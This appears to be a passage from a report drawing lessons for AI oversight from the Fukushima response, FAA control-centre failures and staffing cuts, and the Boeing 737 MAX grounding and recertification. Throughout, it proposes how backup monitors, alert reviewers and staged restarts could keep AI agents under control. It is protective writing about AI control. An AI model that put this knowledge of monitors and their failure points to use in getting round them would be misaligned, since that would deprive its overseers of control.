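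Good shelter also did not prevent mistakes in using backups. At Daiichi, water injection into one reactor stopped for more than six hours during a change of method. The Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* contrasts this with Daini, where staff generally confirmed that the alternative worked before they switched to it. The committee acknowledges that Daini's staff had better working conditions. Still, operators should see any fallback working, including a spare monitor for AI agents, before they turn off the system it replaces.

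On the night of 14 March Yoshida considered sending away everyone except the people needed to control the reactors. TEPCO's president phoned two ministers about a possible evacuation but didn't clearly say that anyone would stay. They understood him to mean that TEPCO would abandon the plant. Kan told the ministers that this was unacceptable and summoned the president. Around 04:00 Kan asked him whether TEPCO intended to evacuate the plant. The president took this to mean a complete withdrawal and replied that TEPCO wasn't planning one. The committee examined recordings of the company's video conferences but couldn't establish that TEPCO had ever intended a complete withdrawal. It also couldn't fully explain the misunderstanding.

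A few hours later most of the workers did leave for Daini, after staff heard what NISA's *Seismic Damage Information (the 24th Release)* (2011) records as the sound of an explosion at reactor 2. A small group stayed with Yoshida, and some of those who had left began returning the same day. The temporary reduction in staff also affected oversight. In plant data timed at 21:05 that evening, readings for reactor 2 were unavailable because operators had evacuated the control room (NISA, 2011).

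The withdrawal was workable because the company knew which people it most needed to keep and had somewhere nearby to send the rest. An organisation can list its essential staff in advance. It should also agree on separate terms for a partial and a complete withdrawal, since ministers and executives spent much of that night discussing a full evacuation that may never have been planned.

### Replacing the regulator and restarting the reactors

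Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, to examine the causes of the accident and the emergency response. The commission reported on 5 July 2012 and called the accident "clearly 'man-made'", according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). Its recommendations included setting out requirements for a new regulator and reviewing the nuclear laws.

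NISA had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 the government abolished NISA and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission outside that ministry. The IAEA says in its Director General's report on the accident that the reforms gave regulators clearer responsibilities and greater authority.

Until the new authority opened, more than a year after the accident, Japan had to rely on the regulator that had failed. NISA's inspectors kept reporting from the damaged plant, and its officials handled approvals for the work there. The new authority took on many of NISA's staff because few other people in Japan had the necessary experience. Replacing a regulator therefore changes its legal position and leadership much faster than its expertise. A government that expects to replace its AI regulator after an incident would need to decide who supervises developers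 until the new one opens.

The authority brought in new safety standards in 2013, with tougher requirements for earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power. Reactors began restarting under these standards in 2015, one at a time. For each reactor, the operator must get approval for the design changes, detailed construction plans and operating rules, and then pass inspections. By custom, it also seeks local authorities' agreement. Courts have stopped some reactors even after the regulator approved them.

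This is a slow form of staged recovery. Unlike in OpenAI's 2026 restarts, the standards were public before the first reactor restarted under them, and the company that wanted to restart couldn't approve its own application.

The conditions for restarting a reactor can extend beyond its equipment, as they did at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant. The authority accepted the design of two reactors there, but later barred TEPCO from operating the plant because of security failures, and lifted the ban only after further inspections. TEPCO restarted no reactor until 2026, 15 years after the accident, when it restarted one at this plant. Fewer than half of the reactors that Japan had before the accident have returned to service, and operators have permanently closed many of the others.

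### Backup equipment in the United States

The IAEA reports that other countries responded by adding backup supplies of power and water. The NRC required US plants to plan a three-stage response to losing all their normal and backup power. Staff first rely on equipment installed in the plant, then connect portable pumps and generators kept on the site, and then bring in equipment from elsewhere.

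The nuclear industry keeps this outside equipment in two regional stores, in Memphis and Phoenix, which are meant to deliver it to any plant within about 24 hours. They are far enough apart that a single natural disaster is unlikely to affect both. Sharing the equipment also costs less than giving every plant a second complete set.

The delivery time determines how much each plant has to keep for itself. On 11 March TEPCO executives told Kan that the batteries for the reactors' remaining cooling systems would last about eight hours. If a plant had the same eight hours and the delivery took 24, its own portable equipment would have to cover

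24 − 8 = 16 hours.

A delivery can also be late. Deputy minister Ikeda needed seven hours to get from Tokyo to Okuma, even with a helicopter for the last part, and heavy equipment is harder to move than a person.

The stores protect the cooling of reactors but not their supervision, for which the NRC has a headquarters operations centre in Maryland and four regional centres, in Pennsylvania, Georgia, Illinois and Texas. An accident at one plant is very unlikely to disable all five. AI regulators could copy this arrangement fairly cheaply, because an official who reads incident reports doesn't need to be near the developer's computers. They would need to make sure the offices don't all depend on the same network provider or AI model.

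### The cost of a long shutdown

Most of Japan's reactors stopped for routine maintenance and then couldn't restart; no single order shut them all. Power companies burned more imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose.

The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied whether the higher electricity prices caused deaths. Prices rose more in some regions than in others, partly because some power companies had depended more on nuclear energy. The economists used these differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use as prices rose, and then how deaths changed at different temperatures. They found that people used less electricity and that deaths rose in very cold weather, which is consistent with households heating their homes less.

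Their method is better than comparing Japan before and after the accident, because that comparison would mix the price rise with everything else that changed in 2011. But regions that had relied on nuclear power may have differed in other ways. The government was also urging people to save electricity, and some would have turned down their heating for that reason whatever the price. These effects are difficult to separate completely, so the direction of the result is more convincing than any exact number of deaths.

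A supporter of the shutdown could blame the deaths on how Japan distributed the cost, and say that the government could have kept the reactors closed while subsidising heating for older and poorer households. That's a fair objection to using the study to argue for a quick restart, although subsidies would only have moved the cost to taxpayers. The study also doesn't estimate how many people a second accident might have harmed, so it can't by itself show that the shutdown was too long.

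The Fukushima accident shows that a regulator has to count the harm from stopping a service as well as the harm from letting it continue. For example, before halting an AI service that hospitals use to schedule treatment, the regulator needs to know how the hospitals will manage without it and for how long.

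## Air traffic control with lost facilities and missing staff

Air traffic controllers supervise aircraft that other people fly, telling pilots how to keep a safe distance from one another. In the United States, most controllers work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA can reduce the traffic they have to supervise by keeping aircraft on the ground, whereas a damaged reactor goes on producing heat whatever its supervisors do.

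The agency did this in 2014, when a fire disabled one of its control centres but the centre's staff were still available. It did this again in 2025, when many controllers stayed away from work during a government shutdown, leaving too few people to staff its buildings, which were all still usable.

### What the Chicago fire destroyed

On 26 September 2014 a contract employee deliberately started a fire at Chicago Center in Aurora, Illinois, one of 21 FAA centres that direct aircraft flying above 18,000 feet. The main official account is *FAA's Contingency Plans and Security Protocols Were Insufficient at Chicago* (2015), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, which the FAA is part of.

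The fire disabled the telecommunications equipment that carried the centre's voice and data links. The sprinklers contained the fire, but their water ruined about half of the equipment racks. Smoke and water also damaged the centre's power sources, telephones, internet connection and weather systems. The software that controllers used to manage traffic couldn't work without the network.

Two independent fibre-optic routes led to the building, so a cut cable outside would not have isolated it. Inside, the main and backup racks stood close together with no barrier between them, and one fire disabled both, a common-cause failure. The man who caused it knew the building, having worked there for about seven years. His last scheduled shift was eight days before the fire, but his pass still gave him access to the equipment room. An estimate that treats the main and backup systems as failing independently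 omits the risk of sabotage by someone who knows where both are.

### An unusable plan and an unusable spare

Chicago Center's contingency plan was only a month old and met all of the FAA's requirements. It covered short outages with very little traffic, and staff discarded it almost immediately.

They needed a way to hand the centre's airspace to its neighbours, and the new plan didn't have one. The FAA had stopped requiring such procedures in 2009, because earlier outages had never lasted more than a few hours and had never disabled several systems at once. That was weak evidence. If long outages happen once in ten years on average, the chance that any particular decade passes without one is still

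e^−1 ≈ 0.37.

Staff went back to a 2008 plan, which did include a transfer of airspace and a map of who would take each part. It needed extensive changes to give the neighbouring centres adequate radar and radio coverage, but it was a much better starting point than the current plan. An organisation that removes a procedure from its plans should therefore keep the old version where staff can find it.

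The FAA also had a spare control centre in Atlantic City, New Jersey, which it had declared ready for activation in 2009. Chicago Center had since moved to new traffic-management software, but the spare still ran the old system. The FAA estimated that activating the spare would take at least four weeks. It repaired Chicago Center in 17 days.

The FAA planned to upgrade the spare only after all the working centres. That was a natural choice, since the working centres handle traffic every day, but it left the spare incompatible with each centre that had already been upgraded. The same thing can happen to a backup monitor for AI agents. If engineers change the format of the agents' logs and update only the main monitor, the backup may start up normally but be unable to read the new logs.

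Chicago Center's required annual exercises hadn't exposed these problems. They were mostly tabletop discussions or fire drills for support staff, and controllers took little part. FAA officials told the auditors, reasonably, that they can't safely switch off live systems to practise, but the centre's own staff thought simulations could be far more realistic. AI developers have less excuse for not practising on live systems, because they can usually stop an internal training run without endangering anyone.

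### Four neighbours take over

Immediately after the fire, the FAA stopped departures at the main Chicago airports. Supporting facilities rerouted high-altitude flights and left more space between aircraft. Chicago's staff then worked with the centres in Cleveland, Minneapolis, Kansas City and Indianapolis to divide the airspace among those four centres and the facilities that handle aircraft nearer to airports.

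This was a form of devolution that the staff had to design during the emergency. Each of the four centres had to modify its software to monitor Chicago's airspace, and technicians had to redirect radio and radar links. Local telephone companies sometimes took days to do their part. Chicago Center's network was down, so its employees sent airspace maps and other vital information over their personal mobile phones.

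The receiving controllers also didn't know the airspace or its procedures, so about 180 Chicago controllers travelled to the other sites. They helped cover gaps in radio and radar and typed in flight data. The scheduling software couldn't assign Chicago staff to other facilities, so managers arranged the shifts by hand on a wall. Smaller facilities also took on work, and the tower at Champaign, Illinois, extended its hours and handled up to four times its normal traffic.

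Moving the staff worked because the fire had disabled their equipment but left them available to work elsewhere. A regulator that transfers its AI incident desk to another agency would face a similar problem, because the other agency may have the legal power to stop a model but not know which engineer to call at the developer. Lending that agency a few experienced staff would help, and the two could agree to this in writing beforehand.

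Several Chicago officials told the auditors that they hadn't realised how much they depended on Chicago Center. The facility that directs aircraft approaching the city's airports had its own short-range radar but received long-range radar data through the center. When it lost that data, it had to direct some aircraft beyond the effective range of its own radar. At Midway, one of the city's two main airports, the ground radar stopped showing each aircraft's flight number, speed and type. A continuity planner can find dependencies like these by tracing each feed back to its source, or by disconnecting it in a test.

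The largest obstacle was processing flight plans manually. Centres normally pass them to one another electronically, but the fire had stopped that. For every departure from Midway, a controller had to radio the pilot for the details, write them on a paper strip, type them into a computer and telephone the approach facility. Pilots waited 20 to 30 minutes to leave. The manual process kept flights moving but limited how many could fly.

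### How quickly traffic came back

The FAA restored normal operations at Chicago Center by 13 October. By then its staff and contractors had built and installed more than 20 racks of equipment, replaced ten miles of cable and restored 835 circuits. They also flew through the whole airspace to test the radio frequencies and new equipment before relying on them. Officials at the centre said returning to normal was in many ways harder than responding to the fire, and they wanted future plans to cover the recovery too.

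Within three days, traffic was above 80% of average at O'Hare, the larger airport, and above 90% at Midway, according to the FAA's reply to the auditors. So the service had largely recovered two weeks before its normal supervision had. The FAA says this did not compromise safety. The DOT Office of Inspector General says that processing flight plans by hand introduced unnecessary risk because it made errors more likely. Both can be right, since a period without an accident doesn't show that the risk stayed the same.

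After the fire, the FAA set targets of restoring the 30 busiest airports to 90% of capacity within 24 hours of a major disruption, and a damaged centre's airspace to 90% within 96 hours. Judging by the three-day figure for O'Hare, the 2014 response would have missed the first target by at least two days. The auditors doubted that either target was realistic with the technology of the time. According to AIN's *DOT Watchdog* (2017), the inspector general still found in early 2017 that facilities weren't fully prepared, partly because controllers lacked the necessary training.

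Money may help to explain the slow progress. The FAA put its own recovery costs at $5.3 million, not counting new telecommunications equipment. Airlines and others reportedly lost more than $350 million, or

350 ÷ 5.3 ≈ 66 times as much.

An agency will buy too little protection if it compares the price of a better backup only with its own repair bill. An AI developer has a similar incentive to underinvest if it counts the cost of its own lost training time but ignores losses to its customers or to the organisations its agents break into.

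### The shutdown of 2025

When the US government shut down on 1 October 2025, air traffic controllers had to keep working without pay. By early November, between 20% and 40% of the roughly 13,000 controllers were absent nationally, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026). Transport Topics' *Flight Cancellations Ramp Up as Airlines Comply With FAA Order* reports that controllers were calling in sick more often, and that most already worked six days a week with compulsory overtime. That left little time for a second job to pay the bills.

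It also left the FAA with almost no reserve, unlike the eight-person team that can lose a third of its members and still fill one post. If 30% of controllers are absent and everyone else works seven days instead of six, the cover is

0.70 × 7 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.82,

or 82% of normal, and nobody can work like that for long. Nor could the FAA send staff from one centre to another as it had in 2014, because the shutdown had stopped everyone's pay at once. An AI regulator that depends on yearly funding has this weakness too. Its government can reduce the risk by setting aside money in advance to pay the people who receive incident reports and can order a system to stop.

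For weeks the FAA slowed traffic wherever a facility was short of staff. Then on 6 November it ordered airlines to cut their scheduled domestic flights at 40 busy airports, starting the next day. It also restricted some visual approaches and limited the hours for commercial space launches. The FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order* explains that US law already allowed the agency to control the use of airspace and required it to put safety first. The FAA therefore didn't need Congress to pass anything new.

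The FAA planned to reach 10% in four steps, but it never went above 6%.

| From | Planned cut | Required cut |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 4% | 4% |
| 11 November | 6% | 6% |
| 13 November | 8% | 6% |
| 14 November | 10% | 6% |
| 15 November | 10% | 3% |
| 17 November | 10% | None |

On 12 November, as the government was reopening, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) announced that the cut in flights would stay at 6%, on the advice of the FAA's safety team. The decision was based mainly on the number of *staffing triggers*, which are occasions when a facility has too few controllers for its expected traffic and managers have to slow or reroute flights. As these became rarer, the FAA (2025) lowered the cut to 3% from 06:00 on Saturday 15 November and watched the system over the weekend. It ended the order at 06:00 on Monday 17 November, after its safety team reviewed the staffing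 figures and safety trends.

This was a staged recovery with a named group advising on each step, which is more than OpenAI or Anthropic has disclosed about its restarts in 2026. However, the last stage, at 3%, lasted only 48 hours and included no ordinary weekday. The FAA also doesn't seem to have said in advance how few staffing triggers it would accept before lifting the cuts.

### Whether the safety data justified the cuts

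Transportation secretary Sean Duffy said the decision to cut flights followed a confidential safety review, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *US orders 10% flight cut at 40 airports amid record shutdown* (2025). Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, asked the FAA to show Congress the risk assessment behind the order. Opponents had a reason to suspect the government's motives because cancelled flights also put pressure on Congress to end the shutdown.

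The FAA gave some of its reasons in the order that set the cut at 6% (Federal Register, 2025). It accepted that its existing measures had "managed risk" until then, but said the risk was rising because delays were growing and unpredictable staff shortages were causing fatigue. It described its evidence as an initial review of the data.

Accidents are too rare to guide a decision of this kind from week to week, so waiting for better data would have meant waiting for more close calls, and perhaps a collision. Staffing and fatigue give earlier warning, and it was clear without a confidential review that unpaid people working six-day weeks were getting tired.

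That supports some reduction in traffic, but not necessarily this one. Staff shortages varied from place to place, while the order applied the same percentage at all 40 airports. The FAA could have continued to slow traffic only where staff were missing. Its best answer is that it couldn't predict where shortages would occur, and that airlines can plan much better for a cut they know about the day before than for a delay that arises the same day. This is a good reason for a general cut, but it doesn't explain why the FAA chose 10%.

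The timing leaves the motive for the cuts unclear too. The FAA eased them as the government reopened, as one would expect if they were meant to pressure Congress. But reopening also meant that controllers would be paid, so staffing should have improved at about the same time anyway.

The case for reducing traffic was strong, but the choice of 10% remains unproven because the public can't examine the analysis behind it. The FAA could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing a rule before the shutdown that tied each level of cuts to a specific number of staffing triggers. An AI developer or regulator can likewise publish a rule in advance that ties cuts in AI use to a measure such as the number of serious alerts that have waited more than ten minutes for a reviewer.

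### How much activity to cut

In both years the FAA followed the same principle of limiting activity to what the available supervisors could oversee. It stopped or slowed flights the first time because handwritten strips made each one more work for controllers, and the second time because there were fewer controllers.

The percentages in 2025 were small beside the staff losses. With a 4% cut and between 20% and 40% of controllers absent, those at work would have had to handle

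0.96 ÷ 0.80 = 1.20 to 0.96 ÷ 0.60 = 1.60

times their usual share of flights. This is a rough calculation, because controllers' work doesn't rise exactly in line with the number of flights and the cut didn't apply to all traffic. Still, the order can't have done most of the adjusting. Much of that must have come from local delays at short-staffed facilities, with the national cut making those delays somewhat shorter and easier to predict.

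Cutting activity by the same percentage as the loss of staff may also be too little. Suppose an AI alert reviewer can check 15 alerts an hour and receives 12, at random moments and with some taking much longer than others. The standard formula for such a queue puts the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review at

1 ÷ (15 − 12) = 1/3 of an hour, or 20 minutes.

If fatigue slows the reviewer by 15%, to 12.75 alerts an hour, the time becomes

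1 ÷ (12.75 − 12) = 1 1/3 hours, or 80 minutes.

The reviewer is only slightly slower, but each alert now takes four times as long to clear. To get back to 20 minutes, the developer has to cut incoming alerts by 19%, to 9.75 an hour, even though capacity fell by only 15%. The busier the reviewers already were, the more the delay grows if the developer doesn't cut incoming alerts.

So a developer should start cutting AI work before its reviewers fall behind, and it should cut by more than the share of review capacity it has lost. It also has to choose what to stop, and research teams know which training runs can wait, just as airlines know which flights they can most easily combine or cancel. But a research team may prefer to keep its most ambitious run, which is likely to need the most supervision, so the oversight team should set the limit in alerts or review hours, not in the number of runs.

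### The ground stop of November 2026

At about 15:30 Eastern time on 13 November 2026, controllers' radio and radar links became unreliable across much of the country, and the FAA halted departures nationwide. The FAA's official account, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, describes the halt as a precaution. Flights resumed at 20:15, after L3Harris, the contractor that runs the communications network, blocked data traffic from two remote sites.

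The backup systems only partly worked. Controllers reported intermittent signals on both their primary and backup lines, and 17 of the 22 regional centres had trouble, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, and controllers used them to safely land nearly 3,500 aircraft that were already in the air, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports. The FAA didn't trust these remaining systems to handle new flights.

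Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress a preliminary explanation on 1 December. By his account, a technician installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, didn't know that the main fibre line had a fault and forced the installation through. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line that spread across the network, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A backup connection between two systems can carry faults as well as data, so it needs a limit on how much traffic it will pass.

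L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Both explanations could be true, because the faulty line may have triggered the incompatibility. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that the day after Bedford's testimony, Duffy asked for an independent investigation of the contractor's management of the network and an audit of the FAA's oversight of it.

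An earlier failure occurred on 21 September, when a severed cable in New Jersey knocked out both the primary and backup circuits at a regional radar facility, as Fox 5 Atlanta notes. Bedford also told Congress that the network behind the November failure was the FAA's old telecommunications system, whose racks had burned in Chicago. After the fire, the DOT Office of Inspector General had recommended that the FAA study the cost of physically separating primary and backup equipment in future investments. Putting them in separate rooms would have helped in Chicago, but it wouldn't have stopped a flood of messages between connected routers.

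The FAA had time to land the aircraft because enough of its equipment kept working. A backup for AI oversight likewise needs at least enough capacity to supervise all work already under way until it can safely stop. Most AI training runs need very little supervision from the backup, because staff can halt them at once. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records is more like an aircraft in flight, because stopping it immediately could duplicate or lose records. A developer should list such tasks in advance and keep enough monitoring and staff in reserve to supervise them until they finish.

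## Returning the Boeing 737 MAX to service

The FAA also certifies aircraft. In March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, which it had wrongly approved, after two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Before the model could fly again, Boeing had to repair it, and the FAA had to convince other countries that they could rely on its checks. The grounding lasted 20 months.

### The crashes and the checks that missed their cause

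The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. This made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in unusual manoeuvres, such as flying close to a stall. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

According to the FAA's account of the return to service (2020), MCAS relied on just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure how steeply the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again five seconds after each correction by the pilot. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed on 10 March 2019, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3, according to the European Union Aviation Safety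 Agency (EASA)'s *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

The first crash, in October 2018, followed a near-miss on the same aircraft the day before. Another Lion Air crew had the same fault, switched off the electric control of the tail and landed safely. Mechanics then cleaned and tested parts of the airspeed and altitude system. The parts passed, and the aircraft took off the next morning on the flight that crashed.

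After the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying and ordered a revised emergency procedure for pilots. This interim measure relied on pilots to identify the fault amid several alarms and correct it in time. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cut-out switches but still lost control.

US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on the agency's behalf. Those at Boeing legally represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them. Some delegation is hard to avoid because the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers while Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*.

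The arrangement's main failure was in how parts of the design were chosen for close attention. Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation as "major" rather than hazardous or catastrophic, which allowed a less rigorous risk analysis. EASA had approved the MAX after concentrating on the new features that others pointed out to it, and nobody had adequately flagged MCAS. The US transportation department's inspector general found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during flight testing. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

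An AI regulator with a few dozen engineers would also have to delegate a lot of testing. It could still decide for itself which changes to a model are serious enough for its own staff to examine.

### Setting the conditions

EASA set four conditions for the plane's return within days of the grounding, according to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*. Investigators had to sufficiently understand both accidents, EASA had to approve Boeing's changes itself and finish its own wider review, and crews had to be properly trained.

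These conditions specified the work to be done without limiting which repairs might be required. Later reviews found faults that had played no part in the crashes. If EASA had required only the MCAS repair in March 2019, Boeing could have met that condition without fixing them.

The FAA used the accident evidence and its review of the system to draw up its own list of seven issues, which covered the software, the cockpit alerts, pilots' responses and the repair of sensors. It also withdrew delegation for the redesign, so its own staff made every finding that the MCAS changes met the regulations. The agency refused to commit to a date for the plane's return to service, and in December 2019 its administrator, Steve Dickson, told Boeing that the company's schedule wasn't realistic.

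The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) gives the main steps.

| Step | What the FAA examined | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Crew tests | Workload and reactions of pilots from four airlines | December 2019 |
| Certification flights | The new software in the air | Week of 29 June 2020 |
| Failure tests | The software's response to faults | 13 August 2020 |
| Software audit | Whether the code met the safety requirements | 14 September 2020 |
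| Training review | Proposed training, with three other authorities | 22 September 2020 |
| Design approval | Boeing's final documents | 17 November 2020 |
| Airworthiness directive | Required repairs, after public comment | 18 November 2020 |

### Redesign and hazard review

The new software compares readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On the Ethiopian flight they differed by 59 degrees. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it has to stop while the pilots can still raise the nose with the control column alone.

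When the two sensors disagree, the software can't determine which is right, so it switches MCAS off. That's safe only because the aircraft doesn't need MCAS to stay in the air, which EASA confirmed in its own flight tests. A developer whose two AI monitors disagree should instead pause the agents, because the agents can't safely run unwatched. Comparing two sensors also can't detect a common-cause failure that makes both wrong by the same amount. EASA therefore got Boeing to agree to develop a further check on the readings.

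The hazard review examined how the whole tail control system could fail and found a very unlikely computer fault that a pilot would have had to correct quickly. In response, Boeing had the aircraft's two flight control computers check each other and shut down false commands. Under the new requirement, recovery from any foreseeable failure of this system should not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

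The review also found that wires to the tail motor ran so close together that damage to one bundle could have moved the tail without a command. Boeing had to separate them. Neither the computer fault nor the wiring had caused a crash, and a review limited to the known cause would probably have missed both.

### Test flights and pilot training

The FAA says the work took more than 60,000 staff hours over more than 22 months, a period that must have begun before the grounding. At 150 working hours a month, that equals about 18 people working full time:

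60,000 ÷ (22 × 150) ≈ 18.

A national AI regulator could manage that number, but it covers only one redesign of one aircraft, and AI developers release models far more often than Boeing redesigns the 737.

The FAA's own flight and simulator tests took only about 50 of those hours. The agency also analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's testing, so it still depended heavily on the company's data. It partly made up for this by choosing what to test and who should take part. Boeing's pilots know the aircraft unusually well, so the crew tests also included airline pilots of varied experience.

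Many pilots hadn't known that MCAS existed. In September 2020, the FAA and the authorities of Canada, Brazil and the European Union tested the proposed new training on crews from several countries at London's Gatwick Airport. The four authorities found it acceptable, and the FAA then published the draft requirements for comment. ch-aviation's *FAA ungrounds the B737 MAX* reports that US pilots had to complete the training before flying the MAX again, and that the FAA had to approve each US airline's programme.

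Starting in spring 2019, the FAA also had a technical advisory board from outside its certification staff review the repairs. The board's members came from NASA, the Air Force and elsewhere, and none had worked on the original approval. Its final report arrived the day before the grounding ended, which left no time for public scrutiny, but the FAA says it had already acted on every recommendation that affected the return.

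Dickson took the new training and flew the aircraft for two hours before he approved its return. Two uneventful hours are little evidence about rare faults, but the flight showed that he was willing to stand behind the order he signed. Everyone also knew who had signed it, unlike in the restarts that AI companies approved for themselves in 2026.

### The directive and the stored aircraft

An *airworthiness directive* is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft. The FAA proposed one for the 737 MAX on 6 August 2020, so airlines, pilots and victims' families could read the planned conditions 104 days before the aircraft returned. The final directive (FAA, 2020) required the new software, revised flight manuals, the wiring change, a sensor test and a flight to check that each aircraft was ready.

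Dickson lifted the grounding in three parts. The legal text, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), immediately released newly certified aircraft and foreign aircraft in US airspace. For existing US aircraft, the grounding order stayed in force until the directive requiring repairs took effect two days later, so US airlines could never legally fly these aircraft without the repairs. An AI regulator could use the same method by keeping a halt in force until the restart conditions become binding.

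Many aircraft had stood unused for more than a year and a half. Mechanics had to test both angle-of-attack sensors on each one with a device that holds the sensor at a known angle. The readiness flight carried no passengers and tested the storage work as well as the repairs. The FAA also instructed its inspectors to check how each airline planned to bring its aircraft back. Each aircraft had to pass separately, even though the design approval applied to the whole fleet. Unlike stored aircraft, copies of an AI model are identical, but the computers, permissions and monitors around them differ, so a developer should check each installation too.

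The FAA also kept the power to issue an *airworthiness certificate* for every newly built MAX. This certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. Authorised Boeing employees had issued these certificates before November 2019, when the FAA took the job back until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes".

### Why Europe took longer

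China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and EASA on 12 March. The FAA waited until 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage linked the two accidents. Regulators also differed on when to return it to service. EASA cleared the MAX on 27 January 2021, 70 days after the FAA, following a four-week public consultation on its own proposal.

In EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2021-0039* (2021), the agency formally declined to adopt the FAA's directive, although it required the same software and wiring. The extra conditions mostly concerned pilots:

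- Crews may cut off a false stall warning, which shakes the control column, and coloured caps on the circuit breakers help them find the right ones.
- EASA temporarily banned certain high-precision approaches, because simulator tests didn't fully support their safety after a sensor failure.
- Boeing had assumed that pilots would notice some autopilot faults within half a second. EASA allowed them a full second and raised the lowest height for using the autopilot to match.
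- The directive itself made the return training compulsory and required checks on the simulators.

The last of these was largely a difference of legal form. The EASA (2020) announcement describes the two agencies' training as "broadly the same".

Whether the second review was worth 70 days depends on how independent it was. All the authorities examined the same data from Boeing, so an omission could have misled all of them. But EASA asked different questions about the data and flew its own tests. Its pilots got simulator results that didn't match those in Boeing's documents, although none of the differences revealed an unsafe condition. In 2017, EASA had accepted others' judgement of what was important, and it had good reason not to do so again. The limits on precision approaches and the autopilot are modest gains.

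EASA's review also had gaps. The pandemic restricted access to Boeing's simulator, so for one type of failure EASA relied partly on tests by the other authorities and postponed its own until after the plane returned to service.

EASA required some changes before the 737 MAX could fly again and let others wait. It gave Boeing 12 months to assess how the cockpit alerts affect pilots, but tied the further check on sensor readings to a later model, the 737-10. In May 2026 Boeing expected to deliver its first 737-10 in 2027, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. When a regulator ties a safety improvement to another product, a delay to that product delays the improvement too. A fixed date, with limits on use if the company misses it, would be safer.

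The regulators also had to decide how to treat each other's approvals. The FAA admitted foreign aircraft if their home authority required the same design changes or something equally safe. EASA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021) let foreign airlines follow either directive but required the return training. Countries could similarly accept another government's tests of a repaired AI model and add a few conditions of their own.

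AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) notes that some European countries still had national bans when EASA approved the plane's return. China kept the MAX grounded until 2023. Its regulator may have had technical concerns, but trade relations with the United States were also poor at the time, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the delay.

### The criticism and the FAA's replies

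By the time the grounding ended, several investigations had blamed both Boeing and its regulator, the FAA, according to *FAA lifts ban on Boeing 737 Max after deadly crashes* (Laris, Aratani and Duncan, 2020). The FAA answered some of the criticisms much better than others.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, said in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an MCAS fault without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. In response, the FAA tested airline crews and removed the need for pilots to react quickly. This response is convincing because it doesn't depend on a more optimistic estimate of how pilots behave.

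A year later, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA and conflicts of interest among employees in the Boeing unit that represented the agency. The FAA said it would work with the committee and had already begun reforms. It had withdrawn the unit's authority over the MCAS redesign and the MAX's certificates, but the unit kept many other duties. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer appoints to such a unit and forbidding managers to interfere with them.

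The most awkward criticism of the return came in a Senate commerce committee report that same month, after the FAA had lifted the grounding. Drawing on whistleblowers, the committee's staff alleged that Boeing officials had coached FAA pilots during a 2019 simulator test of their reaction times. The FAA said a number of the report's allegations were unsubstantiated and that its review had been thorough. If the allegation about coaching is true, the test was worthless. The return didn't depend on that test alone, because crews from four airlines took part in later tests and other authorities ran their own. Still, a company shouldn't be able to speak to the people whose reactions a regulator is measuring.

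### The door plug and the production cap

On 5 January 2024 a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. The plug was a panel filling an exit that the airline didn't need. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) grounded aircraft with the same plug. The aircraft began returning to service about three weeks later, after airlines inspected them using a method the FAA had approved. This return was much faster than the one in 2020 because mechanics could open the panel and see whether the parts were there.

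The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug and refitted it without its four bolts. It blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing, and listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing cause. The FAA replied that since the accident it had fundamentally changed how it oversees Boeing.

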